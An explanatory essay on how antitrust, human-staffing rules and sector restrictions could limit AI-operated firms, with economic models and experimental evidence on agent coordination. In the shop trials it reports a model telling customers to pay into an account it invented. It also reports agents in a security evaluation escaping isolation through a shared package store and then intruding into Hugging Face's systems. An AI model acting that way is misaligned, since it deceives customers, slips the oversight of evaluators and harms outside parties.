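# Limiting the size of AI-operated firms: antitrust, human-staffing requirements and sector restrictions

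## What is an AI-operated firm, and what limits on it have been proposed?

An AI-operated firm is a company in which AI agents do most of the work and make most of the operating decisions, whoever owns it. An AI agent is a program that takes a general instruction, such as "find new customers for this product", plans the steps and carries them out with little supervision. The firm may still have human shareholders, a human founder and a few employees. A rough test is whether its daily production, pricing and sales would continue if all of them were away for a month.

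The size of AI-operated firms is a policy question because they may keep growing past the point where companies run by people stop. Those companies stop growing partly because people are hard to coordinate, and copies of an AI model may be much easier to coordinate. Wei Dai made this argument in a short 2019 post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Dai imagined an "AGI-operated company" whose workers all share the aims of its chief executive, and expected it to grow far larger than human companies do. A government that wants to keep such firms small could use antitrust law, require them to employ people, or confine them to particular fields. It could also regulate a dominant firm's conduct without breaking it up.

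### Developers, users and operators

Most of the writing on AI and monopoly concerns AI developers, the companies that train AI models and sell access to them. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, described fierce competition among the makers of large language models, along with cost advantages for larger firms that may concentrate the market later. Some scholars call the industry a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. They argue that training a model is expensive while answering a question is cheap, and that more users bring more data to train on. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject the label.

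Whoever is right about competition among AI developers, the answer is little help in predicting whether AI-operated firms will dominate their own markets. An insurance broker that rents its agents from a developer could come to dominate insurance broking even if ten developers compete hard to supply it, and their competition would only make its agents cheaper. A monopoly developer might sell to thousands of small firms, none of which dominates its market. A developer that uses its own models to run other businesses is both a supplier of AI and an operator.

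The line between an AI-operated firm and an ordinary company that uses AI tools is hard to draw, because a company can cross it by degrees. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, sorts firms into human-only, mixed and AI-only. In one of its numerical examples, a mixed firm employs 4.58 human specialists (the model allows fractions of a person), and that number falls smoothly to zero as the agents' skill rises from 3 to about 3.3 on the model's scale. The example is an illustration, not a forecast, but in it the firm never visibly changes kind at any one moment. A statute would therefore have to pick a threshold, and "most of the work" could mean hours, tasks or cost.

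A firm can also automate much of its management while people still do the work. Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, reports that the delivery company DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million contract drivers, or about 340 drivers for each employee. On platforms of this type, software handles the drivers' hiring, evaluation, pay and dismissal. DoorDash falls outside the definition because people still carry the food. The example also shows that a company's employee count can be a very poor guide to how many people it depends on.

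### From one founder to no manager

AI-operated firms would differ in how many people remain and what those people do. At one end, a single founder directs many agents. Davis notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and other chief executives expect a "one-person unicorn" (a company worth $1 billion with one employee) soon, and then asks why anyone would need the one person. Dai's company is close to this end if its chief executive is human, because a person's intentions would still guide it even though every worker is an AI.

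In more automated firms, AIs replace the managers too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a company whose workers and managers are all AIs, with copies of one AI executive replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers. Patel is only 25% confident in this picture. *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals*, a report by the consultancy BCG, describes a similar firm in which an AI chief executive sets strategy, a "lead agent" runs each department, and the lead agents add or remove other agents as the workload changes. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reports that OpenAI divides AI development into five stages and reserves the last for systems that can function as entire organisations.

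Even here, someone normally owns the company. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) observes that an entity without human managers tests the limits of existing law, and that ultimate authority over a corporation stays with legal persons even when it has no board. Where a firm sits on this scale matters for policy, because a law requiring one human director would affect BCG's firm but not one run by a lone founder with ten thousand agents, though the founder's company might be just as large.

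### Scale, scope and market power

Suppose a country has 100,000 small businesses that buy bookkeeping from ten firms, each with 10,000 clients. One of the firms is AI-operated. It spends $10 million a year on its system, however many clients it has, plus $100 of computing per client. Its cost per client is $1,100 now and would fall to $200 if it served all 100,000 businesses. This fall in unit cost as output grows is called an economy of scale.

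The bookkeeping firm could add payroll for an extra $2 million, because its agents already hold every client's records. A separate payroll company would need its own $10 million system. The $8 million difference is an economy of scope, a saving from making different things in one firm. Crane (2024), in *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, expects AI to extend such savings across an unusually wide range of products. He argues that designing a car and designing a shoe, which look like different jobs to a human team, may be much the same problem for an AI. He imagines a system that begins by writing insurance and learns to prevent fires, then to build houses, then cars, then aeroplanes. This is conjecture, and Crane leaves open whether AI systems perform worse as they become more general.

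Market power is a firm's ability to hold prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing its customers. Suppose the bookkeeper has won all 100,000 clients. If a foreign bookkeeper with an equally cheap system stands ready to take any client who complains, the firm cannot charge much more than $200, even though it has the whole market. Without that foreign rival, the nearest alternative is a newcomer with 10,000 clients and costs of $1,100 per client, so the firm can charge $1,000 without losing anyone. Hadfield and Koh point out that large firms do not necessarily have market power, and that market power does not necessarily harm consumers. A firm's size is therefore a reason to look at its market more closely, but does not by itself prove market power or harm.

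Concentration is the share of a market, or of the whole economy, that its few largest firms hold. The standard measure for a market is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in it:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is one firm's share in per cent. The ten equal bookkeepers score 10 × 10² = 1,000. A single firm scores 100² = 10,000, the maximum. If two of the ten merge, the index rises to 20² + 8 × 10² = 1,200, and regulators assess a merger partly by that kind of before-and-after comparison. If nobody merges but the AI-operated firm grows to 55% while the other nine shrink to 5% each, the index reaches 3,250. Squaring gives the big firm nearly all the weight, since 3,025 of those points come from it alone.

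### One market or the whole economy

The HHI measures concentration in one market at a time, so it misses a firm's total size across markets, and this gap matters more for AI-operated firms than for most. If the bookkeeper entered every other market in the country and stopped at 10% of each, always against nine equal rivals, the HHI in every market would still be 1,000, yet the company would make a tenth of all the country's sales. If it instead stayed in its own market and took every client at $1,000 each, that market would score 10,000, the highest possible HHI, even though the firm's revenue would be $100 million, a tiny share of a national economy.

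Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, illustrates the difference between power over a market and power over the economy with the 2020 merger of the American telephone companies Sprint and T-Mobile. The merger cut the number of competitors from four to three, and the main danger was higher prices or worse service. It could hardly have given the merged company control of a significant part of the economy. Carvalho fears that AI could produce that kind of control, with political power to match, and wants regulators to measure how much of the economy a person or organisation controls, as well as how much of a market.

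Such a measure would have to follow chains of ownership. In Carvalho's example, an investor buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten more companies worth $1 billion each. The investor then controls companies worth $300 billion with a claim on only about 30% of their cash flow. Carvalho is mainly worried about AI developers, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI-operated conglomerate.

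It remains unclear how likely such a conglomerate is. Patel argues that the first company to automate everything would not necessarily absorb the entire economy. A firm's internal plans need an outside check, which profit and loss provide in a market economy. A company that grew too large could drift away from what its customers want without noticing.

### Three families of limits

Antitrust law regulates firms' conduct and mergers. In the United States it dates from the Sherman Act of 1890, a response to the great industrial combinations. Senator John Sherman defended the bill on political grounds as much as economic ones, saying that a country that would not endure a king should not endure one "over the production, transportation, and sale" of necessities. Today the authorities can block anticompetitive mergers and prosecute firms for forming cartels or using contracts to shut rivals out.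 Crane recalls that from the 1950s to the 1970s an influential school of economists and lawyers also wanted to act against market concentration itself, partly through no-fault remedies, which are orders to break up or change a firm because of the state of the market, without proof that it broke the law. The Chicago School, which had more faith in policing behaviour, largely displaced them.

Antitrust is the only one of the three families that is a developed body of law, with agencies, courts and more than a century of cases. It is also the one campaigners already invoke against AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for AI Action Plan* include robust antitrust oversight by the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to prevent concentrations of power. But antitrust mostly deals with one market at a time, so it is much better suited to limiting the firm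 that does all the bookkeeping than the firm with a tenth of every market.

A human-staffing requirement obliges a company to employ a set number or share of people, or to keep people in certain roles. It would affect the company's size only indirectly, if at all, by restoring some of the costs and friction that AI agents remove. If the requirement were tied to revenue, it would apply in every market the company entered, so in principle it could affect the company's size across the economy as well as in a single market.

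The idea of limiting concentration by requiring companies to employ a minimum number of people seems to exist only in outline. The nearest published proposal is one sentence in *Avoid real AI crisis with smart regulation for business* (March 2025), by the business coach Lisa Christen, which suggests that companies above a certain size keep "a minimum number of human workers per unit of revenue". Christen offered this as one option beside retraining and an automation tax, gave no figure, and meant it to prevent mass layoffs. The research firm Gartner has predicted that by 2032 at least 30% of the world's top economies will adopt "certified human quotas", according to HRreview's *Ania Krasniewska on Human Quotas*. That is a forecast about keeping people involved in work, and it includes no design that a legislature could copy. Davis wants governments to prevent the zero-employee corporation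 through labour law, antitrust and rules on who may own a company, but does not propose a minimum headcount.

Sector restrictions confine a firm to named fields or keep it out of them. They directly limit the firm's share of the whole economy but do nothing about concentration within a permitted field. For example, a firm that may sell only bookkeeping can never hold a tenth of the economy, but it can still take every bookkeeping client in the country.

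Sector restrictions have a legal forerunner in public utility regulation. As Crane describes it, such regulation controlled a monopolist's prices, guaranteed access to its service, and barred it from using its monopoly to dominate neighbouring markets. That last rule is close to a sector restriction, but Crane sets it aside for the age of AI because he expects expansion into adjacent markets to be built into how AI-driven companies work. That expectation could equally be a reason to want such a rule. No detailed proposal to limit concentration by confining AI-operated firms to set fields appears to have been published.

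The proposals so far would restrict the AI itself. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of a digital counterpart to occupational licensing, under which agents would need special training before they could work in law, finance or critical infrastructure. The essay *Keep The Future Human* calls for guarantees that limit what autonomous systems can do. A blog post, *A proposal to prevent job losses from AGI*, suggests that governments measure how general each AI is and encourage the narrow ones. None of these proposals limits how many industries a company can enter, so a firm could comply with all of them while running fifty narrow, licensed agents in fifty different industries.

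## Why might AI let firms outgrow human ones?

Economies of scale favour bigger firms, and a firm that takes over its whole market may be able to raise prices. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" Economists' answers mostly concern the limits of human managers and workers, so AI agents might let firms grow beyond their present size.

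### What stops a human firm from growing

Coase began with the opposite question of why firms exist when people could buy every service from each other. Using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for each job. An employer replaces these contracts with a single one, under which a worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. A firm therefore saves money by doing a job itself whenever organising the job costs less than buying it.

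Coase expected the saving from doing work in-house to shrink as a firm grew. Each extra job would cost more to organise, managers would more often put people and equipment to the wrong use, and some inputs might become more expensive. Suppose a furniture maker can hire a haulier for $100 a delivery. With one van of its own it can deliver for $70, but each additional van complicates the schedule. By the twentieth van a delivery costs $100, so the firm stops there. Software that made vans easier to schedule would lead the firm to buy more, but if the software helped the haulier even more, the firm would end up with fewer vans. Coase likewise argued that the telephone would enlarge firms by making distant work easier to organise, unless it cut the cost of using markets by more.

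Imas and colleagues trace the rising costs of organising to three human limits. People have finite attention and memory. Much of what they know is tacit, meaning hard to put into words, so they lose part of it whenever they hand work to a colleague. Their career interests can also conflict with the firm's aims. Two people building a software product can both keep the whole design in mind and fix a mismatch immediately. Twenty people in several subteams spend more time in meetings, lose details between teams and drift towards their own team's goals.

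### Workers that share aims and can be copied

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai focuses on the costs that arise when workers have conflicting aims. Many industries have large economies of scale, but coordination costs grow faster than the number of workers, partly because ten people form 45 pairs who may need to deal with each other, while a hundred people form 4,950. A company stops growing when the extra coordination costs cancel the economies of scale. Dai imagines a company whose AI workers all share the chief executive's aims. It would have little need to watch for shirking, audit its departments or discount reports that managers had slanted to protect their budgets. Dai expects almost all of these costs to disappear, while the economies of scale remain.

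Dai also sees a gain from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose only one company makes a motor, at a cost of $20, and only one other company turns the motor into a pump, at no further cost. Buyers want 100 pumps minus one for every dollar of the price. If the companies are separate, the motor maker earns the most by charging $60, and the pump maker then charges $80 and sells 20 pumps. A merged company would treat the motor as costing $20, charge $60 for the pump and sell 40. Total profit rises from $1,200 to $1,600, and buyers pay less. In a human conglomerate, the cost of coordinating the two businesses might use up this gain. Dai thinks an AI-operated conglomerate would keep it, and sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AI should not run the whole economy.

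Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* focuses more on attention and tacit knowledge. A human chief executive works from filtered reports and summaries, but an AI executive's attention would be limited only by the chips available to run it. Copies of the AI executive could review every product plan and handle every negotiation, then pass what they learned back to a central model. Copying an excellent AI engineer would also copy its tacit knowledge, which a human successor might need years to acquire. A company could even copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

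Patel takes a related idea from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why outstanding companies do not clone themselves and take over every market. Gwern answered that companies are made up of people, and nobody can copy people. An AI-operated firm could copy its staff and working habits exactly, so a successful one might expand without losing what made it successful.

Neither Dai nor Patel shows that the agents would share the firm's aims. Hadfield and Koh warn that developers cannot specify everything they want from an AI, just as nobody can write a contract that covers every case, so an agent may pursue something other than its intended goal. Patel expects the conflict of interest between managers and shareholders to get worse, because AI managers would know almost everything about the company while shareholders would know as little as they do today. That would hurt shareholders, but it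 would not necessarily keep the firm small.

### Competence, coordination and the best size

Imas and colleagues turned these ideas into a mathematical model by separating two abilities. Competence is skill at particular tasks, such as coding or writing. Coordination is how well workers build on each other's work as the firm grows. In the paper's main numerical example, a firm with m workers, human or AI, has:

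output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^c × 1/(1 + m)

Here L is the firm's competence and c is the average coordination of its workers. The term with e is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly while the firm is small and then levels off. The next term is the benefit of building on colleagues' output, and the last is the loss from spreading attention over more colleagues. The product of the last two terms is (1 + m)^(c − 1), which shrinks as the firm grows if c is below 1.

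The best size is the number of workers at which output per worker peaks. Growth stops paying when the gain from dividing work further, 1.75/(1 + m)², has fallen to the extra loss from coordination, (1 − c)/(1 + m). Solving for m gives the best size, m*:

m* = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

| Average coordination, c | Best size, in workers | Output per worker at that size, if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
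| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.97 | about 57 | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| above 1 | no finite best size | rises without limit |

The human coders and writers in the example have a coordination of 0.75. Twelve coders produce 59.5 units in total when split between two firms of six, but only 57.2 in a single firm of twelve.

As c approaches 1, small improvements in coordination greatly increase the best firm size but raise productivity much less. Raising c from 0.97 to 0.99 triples the best size but adds only about a tenth to output per worker. Even at 0.99, a firm with 17 workers would produce only about 6% less per worker than one with 174. A 6% difference decides which firms survive in a perfectly competitive market, but many real firms survive with costs more than 6% above their rivals'. The sizes are illustrations, not estimates. Imas and colleagues call this formula "a little 'ad hoc'", and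 their general results rest on broader assumptions.

A firm's competence, L, does not affect its best size because it multiplies output by the same amount at every size. A firm of only coders has a competence of 1.8 because it writes poorly, while a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers has a competence of 5. Mixing them raises output per worker from 5.0 to 13.8, but the best size stays at six. Similarly, an AI that beats every human at both tasks but coordinates about as well as the average human works best in firms of about seven copies.

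However, size here means the number of workers, while a firm's market share depends on its output. The six people in the mixed firm produce nearly three times as much as six coders, so it takes fewer such firms to supply a small market. More competent AI could therefore make a small market more concentrated without any firm adding workers. In a market large enough for thousands of firms, this would hardly matter.

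A firm can also change the mix of people and AI agents it employs. Coordination matters more in a bigger firm, so if AI agents coordinate better than people, a growing firm has a reason to replace people with agents. That raises the firm's average coordination, which increases its best size, so it grows again. If people are still the better coordinators, replacing them lowers the average and slows growth. AI could therefore lead to smaller firms at first and far larger ones later, once agents coordinate well enough.

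### When one firm takes a large market

Imas and colleagues call an AI "supercooperative" if its coordination, c, is above 1. Adding another copy then always raises output per worker, though perhaps slowly. At c = 1.1, once the gains from dividing work have levelled off, a firm must grow about a thousandfold to double its output per worker. Splitting a giant firm into two equal firms would lower output per worker by about 7%.

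The paper's Proposition 3 concerns a market where demand grows without limit. If an AI-only firm's coordination, c, is below 1, the number of firms keeps growing, each stays limited in size, and each one's market share shrinks towards zero. If c is above 1, a single firm comes to make almost everything, and the HHI approaches its maximum of 10,000. This is because one firm can produce a quantity Q at a cost roughly proportional to Q^(1/c). When c is above 1, cost rises more slowly than output, so splitting production among several large firms costs more than keeping it in one. The proposition does not cover c = 1.

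A regulator might therefore get little warning before a market became concentrated. Imas and colleagues point out that, near the threshold, an improvement too small to show up in any benchmark could reorganise an economy, while large gains in competence could leave its structure mostly unchanged. In tests, today's AI teams have coordinated at levels below the threshold.

The proposition is about very large markets, and it gives no minimum size for a real one. In the example's niche market, where buyers want at most 200 units, human-only firms survive beside mixed ones even when the AI is supercooperative, because the market is too small for one giant firm to exploit its scale. Also, if coordination keeps improving after one firm has taken a whole market, that firm needs fewer agents to meet demand. Judged by its number of agents, it would then seem to be shrinking, although it still held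 the whole market.

### What the model assumes

Imas and colleagues assume free entry, meaning that every active firm breaks even and no newcomer could enter and make a profit. An outsider can also propose to replace the whole industry with new firms, prices and wages, and succeeds if the change leaves nobody worse off. Under these conditions, a firm that supplies an entire market still earns no profit, because it could be replaced if it charged more. In this model, an equally cheap rival can always enter, which would hold the dominant bookkeeper's price near $200.

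The outcome is therefore efficient, meaning that no other way of organising the industry would give a greater total surplus (the value of the output to buyers minus the cost of the resources used). A limit on firm size could then only reduce the surplus or leave it unchanged. This is a poor argument against limits, because the model rules out monopoly prices and leaves out any political power a giant firm might gain. But it does show that a size limit could reduce output even if it also prevented harm.

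The model also assumes that any firm can rent as many copies of the same AI as it likes at a fixed price. The fixed price makes the model too favourable to giant firms, because in practice a firm that wanted millions more agents might push up the price of chips and electricity, and the higher input prices that Coase described would again slow its growth. But the model is too unfavourable to a firm with sole use of a much better AI, which could grow well past its best size and still undercut its rivals, even with a coordination below 1.

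Imas and colleagues list four things that would probably prevent a single firm from taking over in practice: regulation, competition among AI providers, capacity constraints and rigid supply contracts. They don't estimate how strong any of these would be. Competition among AI providers looks like the weakest, since cheaper agents would lower a giant firm's costs along with everyone else's. Anyone who cites these obstacles as a reason not to regulate is relying partly on regulation.

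### Growing across industries

Firms can also grow by entering other industries. Coase thought that dissimilar activities cost a firm more to organise, but he still expected firms to make several products. A firm would add a second product once it became cheaper to organise than more of the first. If AI agents moved easily between different kinds of work, firms would reach that point sooner and could keep adding products for longer.

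Hadfield and Koh describe three ways in which AI agents might enlarge firms:

- **Scale:** agents produce training data as they work, and the firm can copy any improvement to all of its other agents. Its costs then fall as it produces more.
- **Scope:** skills learned in one field may carry over to others, and AI may reduce the cost of keeping very different capabilities in one company.
- **New markets:** automated research could create products that do not exist yet, and so industries with no established competitors.

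The argument about scope draws on a model from *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (Chen, Elliott and Koh, 2023), which seeks to explain the internet conglomerates of the previous twenty years. Each firm in the model owns some scarce capabilities, which determine how well it competes in different markets. Firms can merge, split up or acquire capabilities that nobody owns. An industry is stable when no firm can profit from any of these moves. A column from CEPR, a research network of economists, similarly represents firms as points in a network with links to their capabilities.

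Suppose one company is good at detecting fraud and another at planning routes. Merging them achieves little if banks need only the first skill and hauliers only the second. But if banks, hauliers, insurers and shops all come to need both, the merged company has an advantage in four markets at once. Chen and colleagues found upper and lower bounds on the size of the largest firm, and showed that both rise abruptly as markets come to value more of the same capabilities.

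Hadfield and Koh apply this result to AI. They argue that an economy could switch suddenly from many specialised firms to a few conglomerates as AI lowers the cost of holding unrelated capabilities together and as different markets begin to value the same capabilities. This could happen even if Proposition 3 does not hold, and such a conglomerate could be the company with a tenth of every market, without dominating any of them. Koh also co-wrote the 2023 model and the model of firm size, so the three papers are less independent than work by three separate teams would be.

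### Shared aims may not be enough

In the comments on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that agents with identical aims would still have to tell each other what they know. When Shah worked in large companies, the difficulty was understanding the company's large and complicated plan, rather than any conflict with its goals. AI agents might face the same difficulty, and explaining the whole plan to each of them could take a lot of work.

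Dai replied that a company could avoid much of this communication by running its divisions as if they were separate companies, an idea taken from the economist Robin Hanson. The chief executive would step in only on the rare occasions when coordination was useful, for instance to make divisions sell to each other at cost. This is a good reason to think that a huge firm need not be less efficient than many small ones, but a weaker reason to expect it to outcompete them, because if coordination is rarely useful, being huge may give it little advantage.

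Shah then pointed out that the divisions would no longer succeed or fail separately, as independent firms do. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts, so the company could close one that lost money. Shah accepted this, but had been imagining that each division would become a monopoly in its field, leaving the company with no replacement for it. By the end Shah was more convinced that conflicting aims are the larger problem for human firms. Dai remained unsure, because Hanson had said that coordination can be poor even when everyone's values match perfectly, and Dai could not find out what else causes it.

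Both agreed that the argument does not apply to separate AI services each trained for a particular task, since these could have conflicting aims. An AI-operated firm that rents its agents from several developers might therefore have some of the trouble with conflicting aims that a human company has, while a firm staffed by copies of one model might not.

Patel's point that a firm's plans need the outside check of profit and loss comes from another of Gwern's arguments, and a division without rivals poses a similar problem. Suppose a carmaker has replaced every independent maker of brakes with its own brake division. It then has no outside price to compare with its costs, so it may not notice that the division has become wasteful. Patel replies that AI-operated firms might manage with less outside guidance, because they could quickly copy successful departments and give them more money and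 computing power. But someone would still have to decide which departments were successful.

This objection is stronger against a monopoly than against a conglomerate, because a firm with a tenth of every market can compare its prices and costs with those of nine rivals in each one. Dai warned more generally about using theory to predict the future, noting that many intellectuals once wrongly expected central planning to outperform markets.

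### AI could also make markets cheaper to use

Coase's point about the telephone also applies to AI agents. If they make it easier to buy a service than to produce it inside the firm, firms should shrink. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) predicts this for fields where knowledge goes out of date quickly. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for businesses that use AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

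The argument starts with the cost of making separate suppliers work together. If 50 suppliers each had to connect directly to all the others, someone would have to maintain 1,225 connections. With a shared protocol, a common technical standard for sending requests and returning results, each supplier connects once, so there are only 50 connections. A company could then send each task to an outside specialist instead of keeping the skill in-house.

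Someone still has to check the results. In Klein and Wieczorek's model, checking a task that involves k suppliers costs:

b × k^g + d × q × k²

The terms b and d are constants, g is below 1 if the same tests can be reused for many suppliers, and q measures how closely the suppliers' results must agree. When q is close to zero, checking ten suppliers costs less than ten times as much as checking one. When the results must match exactly, as when banks settle payments, someone has to reconcile the results of each pair of suppliers. The squared term then dominates, and the advantage of using many separate suppliers disappears.

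AI makes it cheaper to buy from other companies, but it also makes a company easier to manage, so firms could shrink or grow. Klein and Wieczorek think the outcome depends mainly on how fast knowledge changes. In law, medicine and software, a specialist can keep its system up to date and spread the cost over hundreds of clients, while a company that does everything itself has to keep up in every field. They expect AI to make firms larger in logistics, manufacturing and routine transaction processing, where knowledge is more stable. They have not yet tested their model on company data.

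An AI-operated conglomerate might avoid part of this disadvantage by updating one agent and copying the improvement to the rest. The specialist's advantage is also an economy of scale. The legal research provider with the most clients can spread its updating costs most widely, so it may end up supplying nearly every law firm. Klein and Wieczorek expect clients to switch easily between specialists, which would limit this concentration. If switching proved difficult, their argument would be much stronger against conglomerates than against single-field monopolies.

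They also predict a few "massive orchestrators", companies that set the shared protocols, send tasks to suppliers and check the results. One orchestrator could in theory direct millions of specialised agents. Such a company could have very few employees and own few of the agents that do its work, so a regulator who measured its size by either number would miss most of its influence.

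## Are AI-run firms growing large yet?

No AI-operated firm appears to have outgrown its human rivals yet. AI agents can do a fair amount of paid professional work alone, but each agent added to a team contributes less than the one before, and the start-ups that rely on AI most have fewer employees than their peers. Much of this evidence comes from models more than a year old, and some of it does not measure the kind of coordination that affects a firm's size.

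### What agents can do alone

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often evaluators judged the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

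This sixteenfold rise makes AI-operated firms far more feasible, but it doesn't imply that they would be large. Each project in the index is a job for one contractor, so the index measures competence. In the model by Imas and colleagues, greater competence doesn't change a firm's best size.

### What happens when agents work in teams

The most direct measurement of coordination comes from experiments by Ord (2026). Imas and colleagues report that output in these experiments grew in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling a team raised its output by only 40% to 60%. This power corresponds to c, the coordination term in Imas and colleagues' model, which must exceed 1 before a single firm can take over a very large market. With c in Ord's range, the best firm in their numerical example would have two to five agents, compared with six people for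 the human coders.

Adding agents also produced only about half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. Imas and colleagues caution that these estimates don't account for speed. At Ord's rates, ten agents do only three to five times the work of one, but a client with a deadline might still pay for all ten.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In some teams a lead agent directed the others, in some the agents debated as equals, and in some they worked separately and a program joined up their answers. The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, team and task, and gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent. The results varied enormously with the task:

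| Task | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis splits easily, since one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. The steps in the Minecraft tasks depend on each other. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third craft the wall. The team's messages used up computing that the single agent spent on the task.

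Teams of AI agents tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. As models improve, single agents will exceed that rate on more tasks, so adding agents to any given task may become less useful.

In this study, uncoordinated teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate. Imas and colleagues repeat the finding that such teams amplify errors up to 17.2 times, but that number is an estimate of the extra computing that coordination failures caused.

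In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,600 records of seven multi-agent systems at work and found that the systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. Imas and colleagues present these widely cited rates as evidence of friction between agents, but only 32% of the failures came from agents misunderstanding or obstructing each other. Another 44% came from the design of the system, such as vague instructions or unclear roles, and the rest from poor checking of the results. A team's failure rate also reveals little about teamwork unless we know how often a single agent would have failed at the same tasks.

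In most comparisons, a single AI agent does as well as or better than a team of agents. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that one agent almost always matched or beat a team using the same amount of computing. The researchers tested four models in five team designs on multi-step reasoning problems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a similar result by Xu and colleagues, who gave the single agent the same tools and documents as the team.

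If one agent can make good use of an ever larger computing budget, a firm might avoid much of the coordination problem by using fewer, more powerful agents. The Stanford study also found that this approach weakens as a line of reasoning gets longer, because models lose track of relevant information. A firm with thousands of orders a day would still need many agents.

### Newer evidence from 2026

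Results from autumn 2026 have not changed this picture. In a September interview cited by Imas and colleagues, Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the frontier of AI to coordination between agents and the rest to single agents working for long periods. OpenAI has run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems, but its researchers find that training easily gets stuck with the agents working independently. In October, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposed a new classification of how agents miscommunicate. It covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how common such failures are.

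An incident in July 2026 is harder to interpret. During a cybersecurity evaluation, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared store of software packages and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the test would score them, and 700 agents then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues list this as a breakdown of alignment, which it was, but it was also a joint operation that hundreds of agents organised without being asked. Firms may find it easier to get agents to cooperate than to get them to cooperate on the firm's own business.

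These experiments are also an imperfect guide to firm size, because they mostly put several agents on one problem, while many firms do thousands of small jobs that hardly affect each other. A bookkeeping firm with 10,000 clients can give each client to a different copy of its agent, and the copies rarely need to communicate. Its output would grow almost in line with the number of agents, and it would spread its fixed costs over more clients. Poor teamwork should therefore limit AI-operated firms much more in aircraft design than in bookkeeping.

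### Shops run by AI

A few trials have put an AI in charge of a whole business, though a tiny one. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from the testing company Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than it paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to send payments to an account it had made up.

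In a second phase, which it described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper better tools for tracking stock and customers, and added another agent as chief executive. Loss-making weeks became rare, but the chief executive contributed little to this, since it approved far more requests for lenient treatment of customers than it refused. The shopkeeper and chief executive were both versions of Claude. Wei Dai's argument for giant firms relies on workers sharing the same aims, but such workers may also share the same weaknesses, in which case a manager adds cost without providing much of a check.

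*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, 2025) tested models on running a simulated vending machine over a long period. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, often because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and it rarely recovered. These failures did not coincide with the model's memory of past events filling up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

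Imas and colleagues conclude from these trials that AI-run stores get worse over time unless they have substantial scaffolding, meaning extra software and procedures around the model. The trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 might do much better. But they tested only whether an AI can run one shop, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that it could run a thousand at a lower cost per shop.

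### A labour market where one worker can take many jobs

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a simulation which suggests that markets could become concentrated even if agents never learn to work in teams. In each round, agents either bid for freelance jobs or train to improve a skill. Clients weigh an agent's price against its reputation, which improves with good work. An AI agent can accept every job it wins, while a human freelancer with an excellent reputation soon has to turn clients away for lack of time.

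When the researchers let agents hold many jobs at once, those with the best reputations took a disproportionate share of the work, especially when the jobs were similar. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one agent has everything, was 0.70 when all jobs needed the same skill. It was 0.24 when there were 64 different skills, because agents had a separate reputation for each skill and could specialize in different ones.

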